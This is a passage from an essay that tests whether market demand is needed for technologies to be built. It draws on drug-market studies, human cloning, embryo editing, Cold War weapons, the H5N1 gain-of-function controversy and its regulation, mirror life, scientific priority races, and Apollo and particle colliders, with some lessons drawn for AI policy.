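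There is also evidence that drug companies respond more to money than to need. When American states extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, many more patients could get medicines. But Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern, in *Which Markets Don't Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, found no increase in research and development, possibly because Medicaid pays drug companies little. Forecasters who count the people who would benefit from a technology are measuring need, which may have no effect on what companies develop if buyers would pay little.

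### What happens when demand is zero?

These results support the delay claim better than any other claim. If companies put more effort into capabilities with larger markets, a capability without a market should usually arrive later than an equally difficult one that has buyers. An elasticity can't test the necessity claim, which is about what happens when there is no demand. It describes how invention responds to changes in markets of the size the researchers observed, and every drug category in these studies had customers.

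The usual formula makes this easy to overlook. It sets the number of inventions equal to a constant times market size raised to the power of the elasticity. The table shows how much innovation would remain if a market shrank, using the estimate from Dubois and colleagues and the top of the range from Filson and colleagues.

| Fall in market size | Innovation left if the elasticity is 0.23 | Innovation left if it is 1.5 |
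|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 99% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

With an elasticity of 0.23, the formula implies that more than a third of innovation remains when the market shrinks by 99 per cent, but none remains when the market disappears entirely. Nobody has observed that final drop. The formula would produce it whatever the data were, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

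Economic theory gives the same answer for a better reason, but it assumes the point at issue. In the model that Acemoglu and Linn use, companies join the search for a better drug until another dollar of research is worth exactly a dollar. Let δ be the number of new drugs that a dollar of research yields on average, π the yearly profit from owning the best drug, *r* the interest rate and *n* the rate at which better drugs arrive. Owning the best drug is worth π ÷ (*r* + *n*), because the profits last only until a rival finds something better. Setting δ times that value equal to 1 gives

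*n* = δπ − *r*,

and if δπ is smaller than *r*, nobody does any research.

Suppose a new drug costs $800 million to develop, a figure Acemoglu and Linn cite, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Research then starts only if the expected profit exceeds $40 million a year. If the cost fell to $80 million, the threshold would fall to $4 million a year. This example illustrates the budget claim and shows why cheaper research makes smaller markets worth serving. In this model, no research happens without expected profit, however low the cost, because the model includes only profit-seeking firms. Dubois and colleagues note in passing that governments and non-profits may fund research for other reasons. By their figures, the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion in 2004, compared with about $40 billion by the main association of American drug companies.

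Patent counts have a similar problem. Scherer could include an invention only if his team could identify the industries that would use it, so inventions that no industry wanted were unlikely to get into the data, however many there were. Schmookler himself expected "intellectual curiosity, and purely random factors" to play some part, along with money.

### Demand and construction, case by case

We have to look at individual technologies to see what happens without buyers. They fall into four groups, based on whether there was demand and whether someone built a working version. A technology counts as built if someone made a single working example, even if nobody sold it.

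| | Built | Not built |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Medicines for middle-aged Americans; gene-edited babies | A nuclear-powered bomber; possibly cloned humans |
| No demand | More transmissible flu viruses; particle colliders; the Apollo Moon landings | A 10-gigaton bomb; a machine that spreads caviar on roads |

Every entry in the bottom left is a counterexample to the necessity claim. An entry in the top right counts against the sufficiency claim if the demand was strong and lasted. Entries in the bottom right are consistent with the necessity claim, but they support it only if nobody built the technology because it lacked buyers.

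#### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace lists technologies that she guesses would be valuable but that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and several kinds of weapon. She includes a technology if its research or uptake is "drastically slower than it could be", so even one used all over the world can qualify.

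For that reason, most of the list doesn't belong in the top right of the table. Hundreds of nuclear reactors supply electricity, fracking transformed American oil and gas production, and farmers grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale. States have built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though Grace wonders whether some of these weapons are useful. She mentions Covid vaccines because people died while the trials ran, but the vaccines reached the public less than a year after the virus's genome was published. These cases show that caution can slow a technology or limit its spread, but not that it can keep a wanted technology from being built.

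Geoengineering is a weak example for another reason. Cooling the planet would benefit people everywhere whether or not they had paid for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Demand, in the sense used here, could therefore be small even if the need were immense.

Her medical examples are stronger. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Even here need exceeds demand, since most of those deaths occur in poorer countries. Penicillin is a better example, because nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria in 1928, when bacterial disease was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, many of whom could have paid for a cure. Yet according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.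 Similarly, people had woven cloth for thousands of years before John Kay introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and would surely have welcomed a faster loom sooner. Buyers can't ask for a device that nobody has thought of, and inventors sometimes overlook simple ideas.

#### Human cloning

Human cloning looks like the clearest case of a technology that people could build but have chosen not to. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a human baby, but it never produced evidence, and no credible claim has followed.

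Grace suggests that cloning and genetic modification would make countries more competitive. But a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the benefit, and no government has offered to fund this. Individual buyers are easier to imagine. Some pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dog, so a few bereaved parents might pay a great deal to clone a child.

The risks would have stopped people who wanted to clone humans anyway. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the experiment that cloned monkeys needed dozens of embryos for two healthy births. A doctor who accepted similar odds with human pregnancies would face miscarriages, sick children and, in many countries, prison. Human cloning is a poor test of whether demand is enough to get a technology built, because the demand is uncertain and probably small. It is also weak evidence of restraint,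 because we don't know how many people would have tried if the method had been safe.

#### Embryo editing

Grace calls genetic manipulation of humans a notable example of a valuable technology that countries have barely pursued. It is a little too strong to say, as Grace does, that they held back "without explicit coordination", because a 1997 European treaty forbids changes to the human genome that descendants would inherit, and many countries have their own laws.

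Law and custom did not prevent the first attempt to create gene-edited babies. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap and widely available tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in the experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the children gained little from the edit. The edit also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and found that he had acted for fame and profit.

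Embryo editing counts as having demand as defined here, because one could have described the future buyers in advance as parents who want to spare a child a disease. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment wanted healthy children, but they were not customers in the ordinary sense, since his team covered the cost of their fertility treatment. There are fewer potential buyers than it seems, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one without editing. Parents who wanted taller or smarter children would be a larger market, but many genes of small effect influence those traits, and nobody knows how to edit them all safely.

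The experiment suggests that restraint is unreliable when the work is cheap. Nearly all scientists in the field held back, but a small team went ahead with ordinary laboratory equipment. Prison sentences may have discouraged imitators. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to try it.

Investors have begun to fund embryo editing despite the caution around it. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be safe, and a New York start-up, Manhattan Genomics, set out with a similar aim. Neither had reported a pregnancy by the end of that year, and commercial embryo editing was still research without a product. Embryo editing has been possible in a crude form since 2018, but caution has delayed a service that parents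 could buy.

### Did a lack of buyers stop the abandoned weapons?

Cold War weapons programmes produced many frightening designs. Most of them belong outside the bottom right of the table, where they first appear to fit, because a government that pays for a weapon it intends to use is a buyer.

For 15 years, the United States wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. It spent about $1 billion on the project before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The bomber was expensive, the shielding needed to protect the crew was extremely heavy, a crash would have scattered radioactive material, and long-range missiles were taking over its job. Project Excalibur, an X-ray laser to be powered by a nuclear explosion, also had plenty of government money in the 1980s but never worked well enough to become a weapon.

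Other supposedly abandoned designs were given up only after people had built and tried them, which is different from never building them. American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to wash out supply routes, and the treaty against weather warfare came later. In 1963 the United States put several hundred million tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. It didn't repeat the experiment, since communications satellites did the job better.

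Radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust over enemy territory, come closer to being a case where weak demand kept a technology from being built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered them and lost interest. Short-lived material decays in storage, and long-lived material contaminates ground that an army may want to occupy. Generals also had little use for radiological weapons because ordinary nuclear bombs were more destructive.

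The best candidate is a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the 1950s, with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It made little military sense because the distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. Teller's bomb would have had 10,000 times the yield of a one-megaton bomb but flattened only about 460 times the area. An air force could flatten over 20 times as much area by dividing the same yield among 10,000 one-megaton bombs, and it could choose the targets.

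Even in this case we can't be sure that a lack of use was decisive. People who saw no use for the bomb were also horrified by it, and it would have cost a great deal, so it might have gone unbuilt even if they had seen a use for it. To show that demand is necessary, we would need cases in which a project was affordable and nobody feared or forbade it, but it went unbuilt because there was no buyer. Grace's caviar machine meets those conditions, but nobody was curious about it or hoped to become famous by making it either, so it shows only that people don't build things for no reason.

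A design that one country abandons can also be built later by another. In 1964 the United States tested a reactor for a nuclear-powered cruise missile on the ground and cancelled the project within weeks. Intercontinental missiles could do the same job, and the cruise missile would have left radioactive exhaust over any country it crossed. In October 2025 Russia announced that its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres. For six decades the design would have looked like a reliable example of something nobody wanted enough to build, but such examples only cover decisions made so far by those who have considered the technology.

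### Why the table gives no base rate

The number of cases in each part of the table can't be turned into a probability that a technology without buyers will be built. That would require dividing the number built by the total number that somebody could have built, and nobody knows the total. A finished machine leaves photographs, users and sometimes victims, but a rejected idea may leave only a memo in a closed archive, or no record at all.

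The resulting error can be large. Suppose people build 100 of 1,000 ideas that have no buyers, and records survive for 90 of those 100 but for only nine of the 900 that nobody built. A historian who finds all 99 records will conclude that 91 per cent of such ideas get built, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

People who compile lists of cases can introduce the opposite error by choosing cases that suit their argument. They may collect refusals to show that humanity can refuse a technology, or projects that went ahead without customers to refute the necessity claim. Either way, they will prefer dramatic cases, such as a bomb that could wreck a continent, to minor ones, such as a kitchen gadget that never got past a sketch. Descriptions of demand are also unreliable because people judge demand in hindsight. Former sponsors of a failed project may say that nobody needed it, and a government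 that abandoned a project out of fear may say that the design would never have worked.

There is also no natural way to count ideas. Anyone can make up worthless machines, such as caviar spreaders for roads, railways and runways, and push the share of ideas that get built as close to zero as they like. The share is meaningful only if it is limited to proposals that somebody seriously wanted to pursue. But any such proposal already has some support, which may or may not amount to demand.

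A fairer sample would start from a list that people drew up before they knew the outcome, such as every project that a defence ministry or research funder had under review in a given year. Researchers could record which proposals had a buyer and what each would cost, and then follow all of them. Without such a sample, the cases can refute a claim that something never happens and show what kinds of motive and obstacle to look for, but they can't show how often a technology without buyers gets built.

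## Why did scientists make flu viruses more transmissible when no market asked for it?

People who worry about AI often point to two bird flu experiments that look like a counterexample to the necessity claim. In 2011 the public learned that two groups of virologists had each made a form of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

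H5N1 rarely passes between people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. A strain that stayed this deadly and spread as easily as ordinary flu could have killed many millions. The experiments are the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of that research is harmless, and the dispute is over work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

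### Who paid, and for what?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported both groups. According to The Intercept (2022), the money came from NIAID, the part of the NIH that deals with infectious diseases, and reached Fouchier through a grant to an American institution. The Gates Foundation (2009) also backed Kawaoka, announcing a five-year grant of $9.5 million for an international project he led. Czopek (2024), in *No, the Gates Foundation didn’t fund research to make the ‘bird flu’*, reports that some of that grant went to the ferret study. The grant averaged $1.9 million a year for a project with several parts, so the ferret study probably cost a few million dollars at most. Gain-of-function experiments made up only about 1 per cent of NIAID's spending on flu research, according to The Scientist.

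When the grant began, Kawaoka explained its purpose by saying that controlling an outbreak depends on recognising early which new viruses could cause a pandemic (Banak, 2009, *UW-Madison receives $9.5 million Gates Foundation grant*). If scientists knew which mutations help a bird virus spread between mammals, they could look for those mutations in samples from wild birds and poultry, and governments could start work on a vaccine sooner.

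Fouchier also wanted to settle an argument. H5 viruses had never evolved to spread through the air between people, and some of his colleagues concluded that they never would. "To me, that was weak," he told Medical Xpress (2011). He spent about a decade testing the assumption in a high-security laboratory that his employer built for the purpose.

The two scientists stood to gain an answer to a question that divided their field, papers in the two most prestigious scientific journals, and a better chance of the next grant, though neither was developing the virus as a product. Scientific credit motivates researchers in every field, and dramatic results earn more of it. Critics accused Fouchier of stressing the danger when he announced his findings and playing it down once officials became alarmed.

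### Was pandemic preparedness a form of demand?

A defender of the necessity claim could reply that governments were the buyers. They spend heavily on vaccines, antiviral drugs and disease surveillance, and they wanted warning of the next pandemic. Kawaoka had named the use and the likely users before the work started, as the definition of demand requires for a new product.

On the narrow definition, the flu experiments had funders but little or no demand. The NIH and the Gates Foundation supported a line of research rather than buying a virus. They left the scientists to pursue it, and the scientists published the results in journals that anyone could read. There was certainly demand for preparedness, which makes this a serious objection, but funders can want preparedness without being willing to pay for every possible means to it.

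If we count the grants as demand, the claim that demand is necessary survives this case, but this does not help the larger argument about dangerous AI. A government that fears a capability has a reason to pay someone to build and study it, and AI researchers already train models to misbehave to study how they do it. If such spending is demand, the premise that no buyer wants the capability will be false for many of the capabilities people fear most.

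#### Did the experiments make anyone better prepared?

Whether the research worked is a separate question from whether anyone demanded it, since what people pay for can differ from what is useful. The people who funded the research were among its defenders. In December 2011 Anthony Fauci, the head of NIAID, published a newspaper article with Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, titled "A flu virus risk worth taking". Wain-Hobson notes in *Chilled Virology*, a critical reading of the article, that it opened by contrasting H5N1 with seasonal flu, which kills fewer than 1 per cent of the people it infects.

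Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who studies biosecurity, told Czopek that researchers had not known whether this bird flu could become a problem for mammals and wanted genetic markers to watch for. She argued that the equivalent of such experiments happens in nature on a vast scale, whether or not people are ready for the results. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university said that findings from the research funded by the Gates grant have helped monitor bird flu viruses in the wild.

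The best-known critic is Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist formerly at Harvard and now at Stanford. In 2014 he and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory might have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the total chance would be about 1 to 10 per cent.

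Fouchier replied that these figures did not reflect the precautions at his laboratory, such as vaccinating the staff. He calculated that an infection would start there and spread less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. His laboratory may well have been safer than average, but the chance that he had overlooked something was surely much larger than the risk he calculated.

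Critics also doubted the benefits. A mutation that helps one strain spread may do nothing in another, and few countries test animal viruses quickly enough to give much warning. Scientists can also study transmission more safely, for example with strains that already circulate among people. In its reply, the university showed that laboratories use the findings. To answer the critics, it would also have to show that somebody acted sooner because of the findings and that safer research could not have produced them.

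Weak demand may remove a check on dangerous research as well as an incentive for it, because customers who buy a poor product can usually find out and stop paying. The intended benefit of the flu research was a warning that might not be needed for decades, so funders had to rely on expert opinion, and most of the experts were virologists. A panel of leading specialists did consider work of this kind beforehand. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes one of its members, Robert Webster, as saying that the panel looked closely at laboratory safety, but that worries about deliberate misuse "didn't really surface".

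### Did money or norms control the work?

The rules have changed repeatedly since 2011, which gives some evidence about what restrains such research. If norms among scientists matter most, the work should stop when researchers decide it is wrong, but if funding matters most, it should stop and restart with the grants.

#### The voluntary pause, 2012

The first restraint came from scientists. In December 2011 a federal advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. The next month about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to suspend their work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They meant the pause to last 60 days, but it lasted a year. Meanwhile the board dropped its objection to publishing revised versions of the papers, and both came out in mid-2012.

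No government had ordered the pause, so it is a real example of a norm restraining research. But the researchers had agreed only to wait for better rules and public explanation, and had never accepted that the experiments were wrong. When they ended the pause in January 2013, those who relied on US funding still could not start. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*, they had to wait for new US guidelines and then pass a review that would take about three to four weeks. Fauci had expected this delay and predicted that scientists without NIH money would resume first. An official said the same guidelines would have allowed funding for both of the 2011 experiments.

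#### The funding pause and the review framework, 2014 to 2024

In 2014 Lipsitch and other critics formed the Cambridge Working Group, which warned that creating new and highly transmissible strains posed "substantially increased risks". That October the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research while it assessed the dangers. PBS Wisconsin reports that the moratorium covered the H5N1 experiments at Kawaoka's university. A laboratory with other money could legally have continued. The NIH later exempted about half of the projects it had stopped.

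The government ended the moratorium in December 2017. Proposals to make viruses more dangerous now had to pass an additional review before the NIH would fund them, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A federal panel then approved two H5N1 projects in the two laboratories that had started the controversy. It did not tell the public, according to a summary of *Science*'s reporting in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Officials confirmed the approvals after critics protested, but kept the risk reviews secret.

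This is the strongest evidence that funding controlled the work. Three years without grants did not persuade either laboratory to give up this line of research, and both returned to it when money was available. The NIH knew how much power it had. According to The Intercept, officials once threatened to end a laboratory's grant unless the university changed course. But the agency rarely used that power, and it was overseeing the safety of research it had chosen to fund.

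In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought they were much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would still learn little about the riskiest projects.

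#### From suspension to prohibition, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The NIH and other agencies stopped 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so some scientists thought the order was stopping the wrong research. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

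The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results. Two of these are making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it can infect, which seem to cover both of the 2011 experiments. In 2013 an official had said the same experiments would qualify for funding. The work had no customers, so a fall in demand can't explain the reversal. The funder changed its position under pressure from a public that had lived through Covid and heard years of argument over whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

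The policy still works through federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report dangerous gain-of-function work even when someone else pays for it. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for it. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued it and set up an independent review board.

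Scientists still disagree whether the prohibition is a good idea. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warned that it would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". After 15 years, many virologists still regard the experiments as a public service. If virologists had come to see them as wrong, the government would have had little to prohibit.

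### Why did scientists turn against mirror life?

Biologists have behaved very differently over mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in nature. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

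In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists described these dangers in *Science* and argued that nobody should make mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of them had previously worked toward making such organisms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken part in a US-funded project to build a mirror cell and abandoned it because of the risk.

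The call has had some effect. As of July 2026, Ireland knew of no group that was actively trying to make a mirror organism. The American policy of that month excludes some research from funding, including the creation of mirror organisms. But no country has passed a law against making them, and Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. Some researchers are preparing in case restraint fails. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes work on ways to detect mirror organisms.

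The incentives had been similar. Whoever made the first mirror cell would become famous, and public funders in the European Union, the United States and China had paid for mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Four differences probably explain why the outcome was not the same:

- **Timing.** The flu researchers already had their results when the controversy began. Experts think a mirror organism is still 10 to 30 years away, so scientists who gave up the goal lost a distant hope and not a finished paper.
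- **What they could keep.** Mirror-image molecules are useful without a mirror organism. Some last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good drugs, and researchers can go on studying them. Fouchier and Kawaoka thought they needed the transmissible virus itself to answer their question.
- **The case for preparedness.** A transmissible form of H5N1 might evolve in nature, so defenders could argue that it was better to study one first. Nobody expects a mirror bacterium to evolve, and the simplest way to be safe from one is not to make it.
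- **Who gave the warning.** The scientists who raised the alarm about mirror life included people who had wanted to build it. Critics of the flu experiments were mostly people who did other kinds of research.

Mirror life does not support the necessity claim. Funders were willing to pay for it even though it had no buyer, and the main reason nobody has made it is that nobody knows how. It is better evidence that scientists can agree to hold back, though they have not yet had to do so when success was close. Holding back will become harder as the technical obstacles shrink. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would let more people try.

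Buyers could still end up paying for most of the steps towards a mirror cell, even though none of them wants one. Drug companies have good reasons to pay for mirror-image molecules, and other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. Ireland reports that some experts fear combining the two could one day let a terrorist, a hostile state or a curious scientist make a mirror cell.

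### What does the case show about AI?

One lesson people have drawn from gain-of-function research in debates about AI is that dangerous work doesn't need a profit motive. A few people were enough to make flu viruses more transmissible, and they had respectable motives, public money and official approval. This undercuts an argument from an online discussion, where a newcomer to the subject doubted that AGI was inevitable because few people are determined to create the next big virus.

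Some writers have doubted that governments would stop dangerous AI, since they had not even stopped gain-of-function research, which had fewer defenders and made almost nobody rich. Others replied that one case proves little, and that governments may take AI more seriously because it matters more to their economies and armies. They noted that the United States had already restricted sales of AI chips to China at considerable cost.

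The 2026 policy makes the pessimists' version out of date, at least for research with American public money. One participant in these discussions had guessed that a ban might take 50 years, but it took about 15 from the first controversy. That is encouraging about whether governments can act, but much less so about how quickly. The first lesson still holds, because scientists had done the experiments long before the government refused to fund them.

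How far the first lesson extends to AI depends on cost. The flu experiments refute the necessity claim, if we accept that the grants were not demand, but they barely weaken the budget claim. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs at least twenty times as much as the whole Gates grant. A funder willing to risk a few million dollars on an interesting question may refuse to spend a hundred times more.

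About 40 researchers could pause most of the work on transmissible H5N1 because so few laboratories had the skills, equipment and permission to do it. There are far more AI researchers, they work in many countries, and their employers compete with each other. A norm among them would be harder to establish, and one laboratory could do more to undermine it by ignoring it.

Finally, gain-of-function research had one dominant funder, the US government. It could delay Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam because he depended partly on American grants. The leading AI companies are funded by investment and sales, so no single agency can stop their research by withholding a grant. In that respect, the virus research should have been easier to stop than AI, yet the flu experiments remained eligible for public money for most of the 15 years after they caused an outcry.

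The analogy is therefore closest for capabilities that are cheap to add to an existing model. A small team that could give a published model a dangerous ability for a few million dollars would be in roughly the same position as Kawaoka when the Gates Foundation awarded his grant.

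## What does prestige pay for, and when does the money stop?

The budget claim is about expensive work, and the bird flu experiments were too cheap to test it. Governments have spent thousands of times as much on projects expected to bring prestige but nothing to sell. They have also abandoned such projects, in one case after spending about $2 billion.

### Why scientists race

Basic research seldom produces anything marketable, so scientists build their careers on credit for being the first to disclose a finding, as Hill and Stein explain in *Race to the Bottom*. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight over who was first because recognition is their main reward. He later assembled 264 cases in which two or more people had made the same discovery and so could dispute who was first.

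The "priority rule" gives credit for a discovery to the scientist who publishes first, which looks harsh on someone who did the same work and finished a week later. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David defended the rule in 1994 on practical grounds. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard a scientist worked, but they can see who published first, and a second report of the same fact adds little. The rule also encourages openness, because a secret discovery earns no credit. In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens added that the rule spreads scientists across competing approaches in roughly the proportions that serve society best.

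The priority rule can draw a lot of effort into a question that no customer cares about. Suppose being first is worth $1 million, each attempt costs $100,000 and every team has the same chance. Teams will keep entering until there are ten, at which point each expects only to break even. Together they will have spent the whole $1 million on one result.

Real races are less extreme. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. Teams that lost a race received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, so the winner of a two-team race gets about 56 per cent of the pair's citations. An earlier version, Hill and Stein (2023), describes the races as "not winner-take-all" and reports that losing made a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish.

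But scientists act on the loss they expect. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), they guessed that losing a race would reduce their citations by 59 per cent, nearly three times the real penalty. This fear makes them hurry: biologists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on less sought-after proteins, and their work was significantly worse. Hill and Stein expected this because the most promising projects attract the most rivals.

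Claiming credit for a result can also stop others from finishing the work, because people earn much more prestige for a first result than for tidying it up afterwards. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academia to found a company. He hoped that somebody younger would write out the proof, but his claim had removed their reason to do so.

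### What do scientists pay to do science?

Scientists may accept lower pay for the chance to earn credit, but comparing salaries is a poor way to test this. The best researchers tend to get both more money and more freedom, so freedom can appear to come with higher pay even if each scientist gives up money for it.

The economist Scott Stern got around this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He asked biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, including those they had turned down. He could then compare offers to the same person, so differences in ability between scientists did not affect the comparison. Employers who let scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less pay, and those who let them follow their own research interests also offered less. The pattern held among jobs outside universities, but it appeared only when he compared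 offers to the same person.

Stern's sample was small and covered one field, and scientists vary a good deal around the average. Many who want careers in industry care little about publishing and would not give up any pay for it. Companies may also benefit from letting researchers publish, since those who take part in open science can keep up with discoveries elsewhere. That benefit should push pay up, so the discount Stern measured may understate how much scientists value the freedom to publish.

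A discount of this size lowers the cost of research without buyers, but the research is still expensive. If salaries are half of a project's cost, cutting them by a quarter saves an eighth of the total. Researchers can in effect donate part of their pay, but someone still has to buy the particle accelerator or the computer chips.

### Three projects that scientists could not have paid for

Apollo, the Superconducting Super Collider and the Large Hadron Collider all needed far more money than scientists could have contributed. Apollo was the American programme to land people on the Moon. The other two were particle colliders, machines that smash particles together so that physicists can study what comes out.

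| Project | Approximate cost | Main sponsor | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $26 billion by 1973, or about $260 billion in 2020 money | United States | Beat the Soviet Union to an impressive achievement in space | Six landings, 1969 to 1972 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Estimates rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion | United States | Discover new particles and keep American physics in the lead | Congress cancelled it in 1993 |
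| Large Hadron Collider | 4.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator, roughly $4 billion | European states, through the laboratory CERN | Discover new particles and understand what matter is made of | Running since 2008 |

#### Apollo

The American government had no practical use for a person on the Moon, even though its space agency, NASA, was Apollo's customer and bought rockets and spacecraft from companies such as Boeing and Grumman. The government already had missiles, and the Saturn V rocket was far too large and took far too long to prepare to be used as one. President Kennedy wanted the world to see Americans reach the Moon first. In a recorded meeting in 1962, he told the head of NASA "I'm not that interested in space" and said the reason to spend so much was to beat the Russians.

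The public was not very interested either. The historian Roger Launius collected polls from the period and found that 45 to 60 per cent of Americans consistently thought the government was spending too much on space. A bare majority said Apollo was worth the cost only around the time of the first landing, in July 1969. Voters tolerated the programme but did not demand it, so its funding depended on what presidents and Congress thought of the Soviet threat.

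NASA's share of federal spending began to fall before anyone reached the Moon. It peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, fell below 2 per cent by 1970 and was about 1 per cent by 1975. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, although it had already bought the rockets. The Vietnam War and social programmes were competing for the same money, but more landings would also have brought the United States little extra prestige, because it had already won the race to the Moon.

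#### The two colliders

President Reagan approved the Super Collider in 1987. It was to run through an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas and produce collisions nearly three times as energetic as those planned for the Large Hadron Collider. By the time Congress cancelled it, contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

Rising costs contributed to the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, but other projects have survived rising costs. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 had weakened the case for proving American superiority. Officials had counted on large foreign contributions, but most never came, perhaps because few countries wanted to pay for a machine meant to keep the United States ahead of them. Many members of Congress lost interest once their own states were out of the running for the site. Some physicists in other fields opposed the collider because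 they feared for their own grants. The International Space Station, which was also expensive and had a disputed purpose, survived in the House of Representatives by one vote that same year. It had foreign partners and contractors in many states.

CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, 14 months after Congress cancelled the Super Collider. Support in Europe was not much firmer than in the United States. Germany and Britain argued over who should pay, and in 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, obtained cuts in members' contributions. CERN borrowed to cover the gap and carried on. It could do so because a treaty binds its members to contribute in proportion to their national incomes, so the project didn't depend on a new vote in one parliament every year. The United States, Japan and others also contributed, and CERN already had a 27-kilometre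 tunnel from an earlier machine.

Rivalry started two of these projects but was a poor way to sustain them, since a rival can lose or disappear. Shared costs and a permanent institution seem to have worked better, but we can't tell from three cases how much each of these mattered. The Large Hadron Collider was also cheaper and less ambitious than the Super Collider, and might have survived in Texas too.

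### Why do AI companies solve famous mathematics problems?

AI companies have worked on mathematics for years, although few customers pay for proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI also paid the research group Epoch AI to write much of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check.

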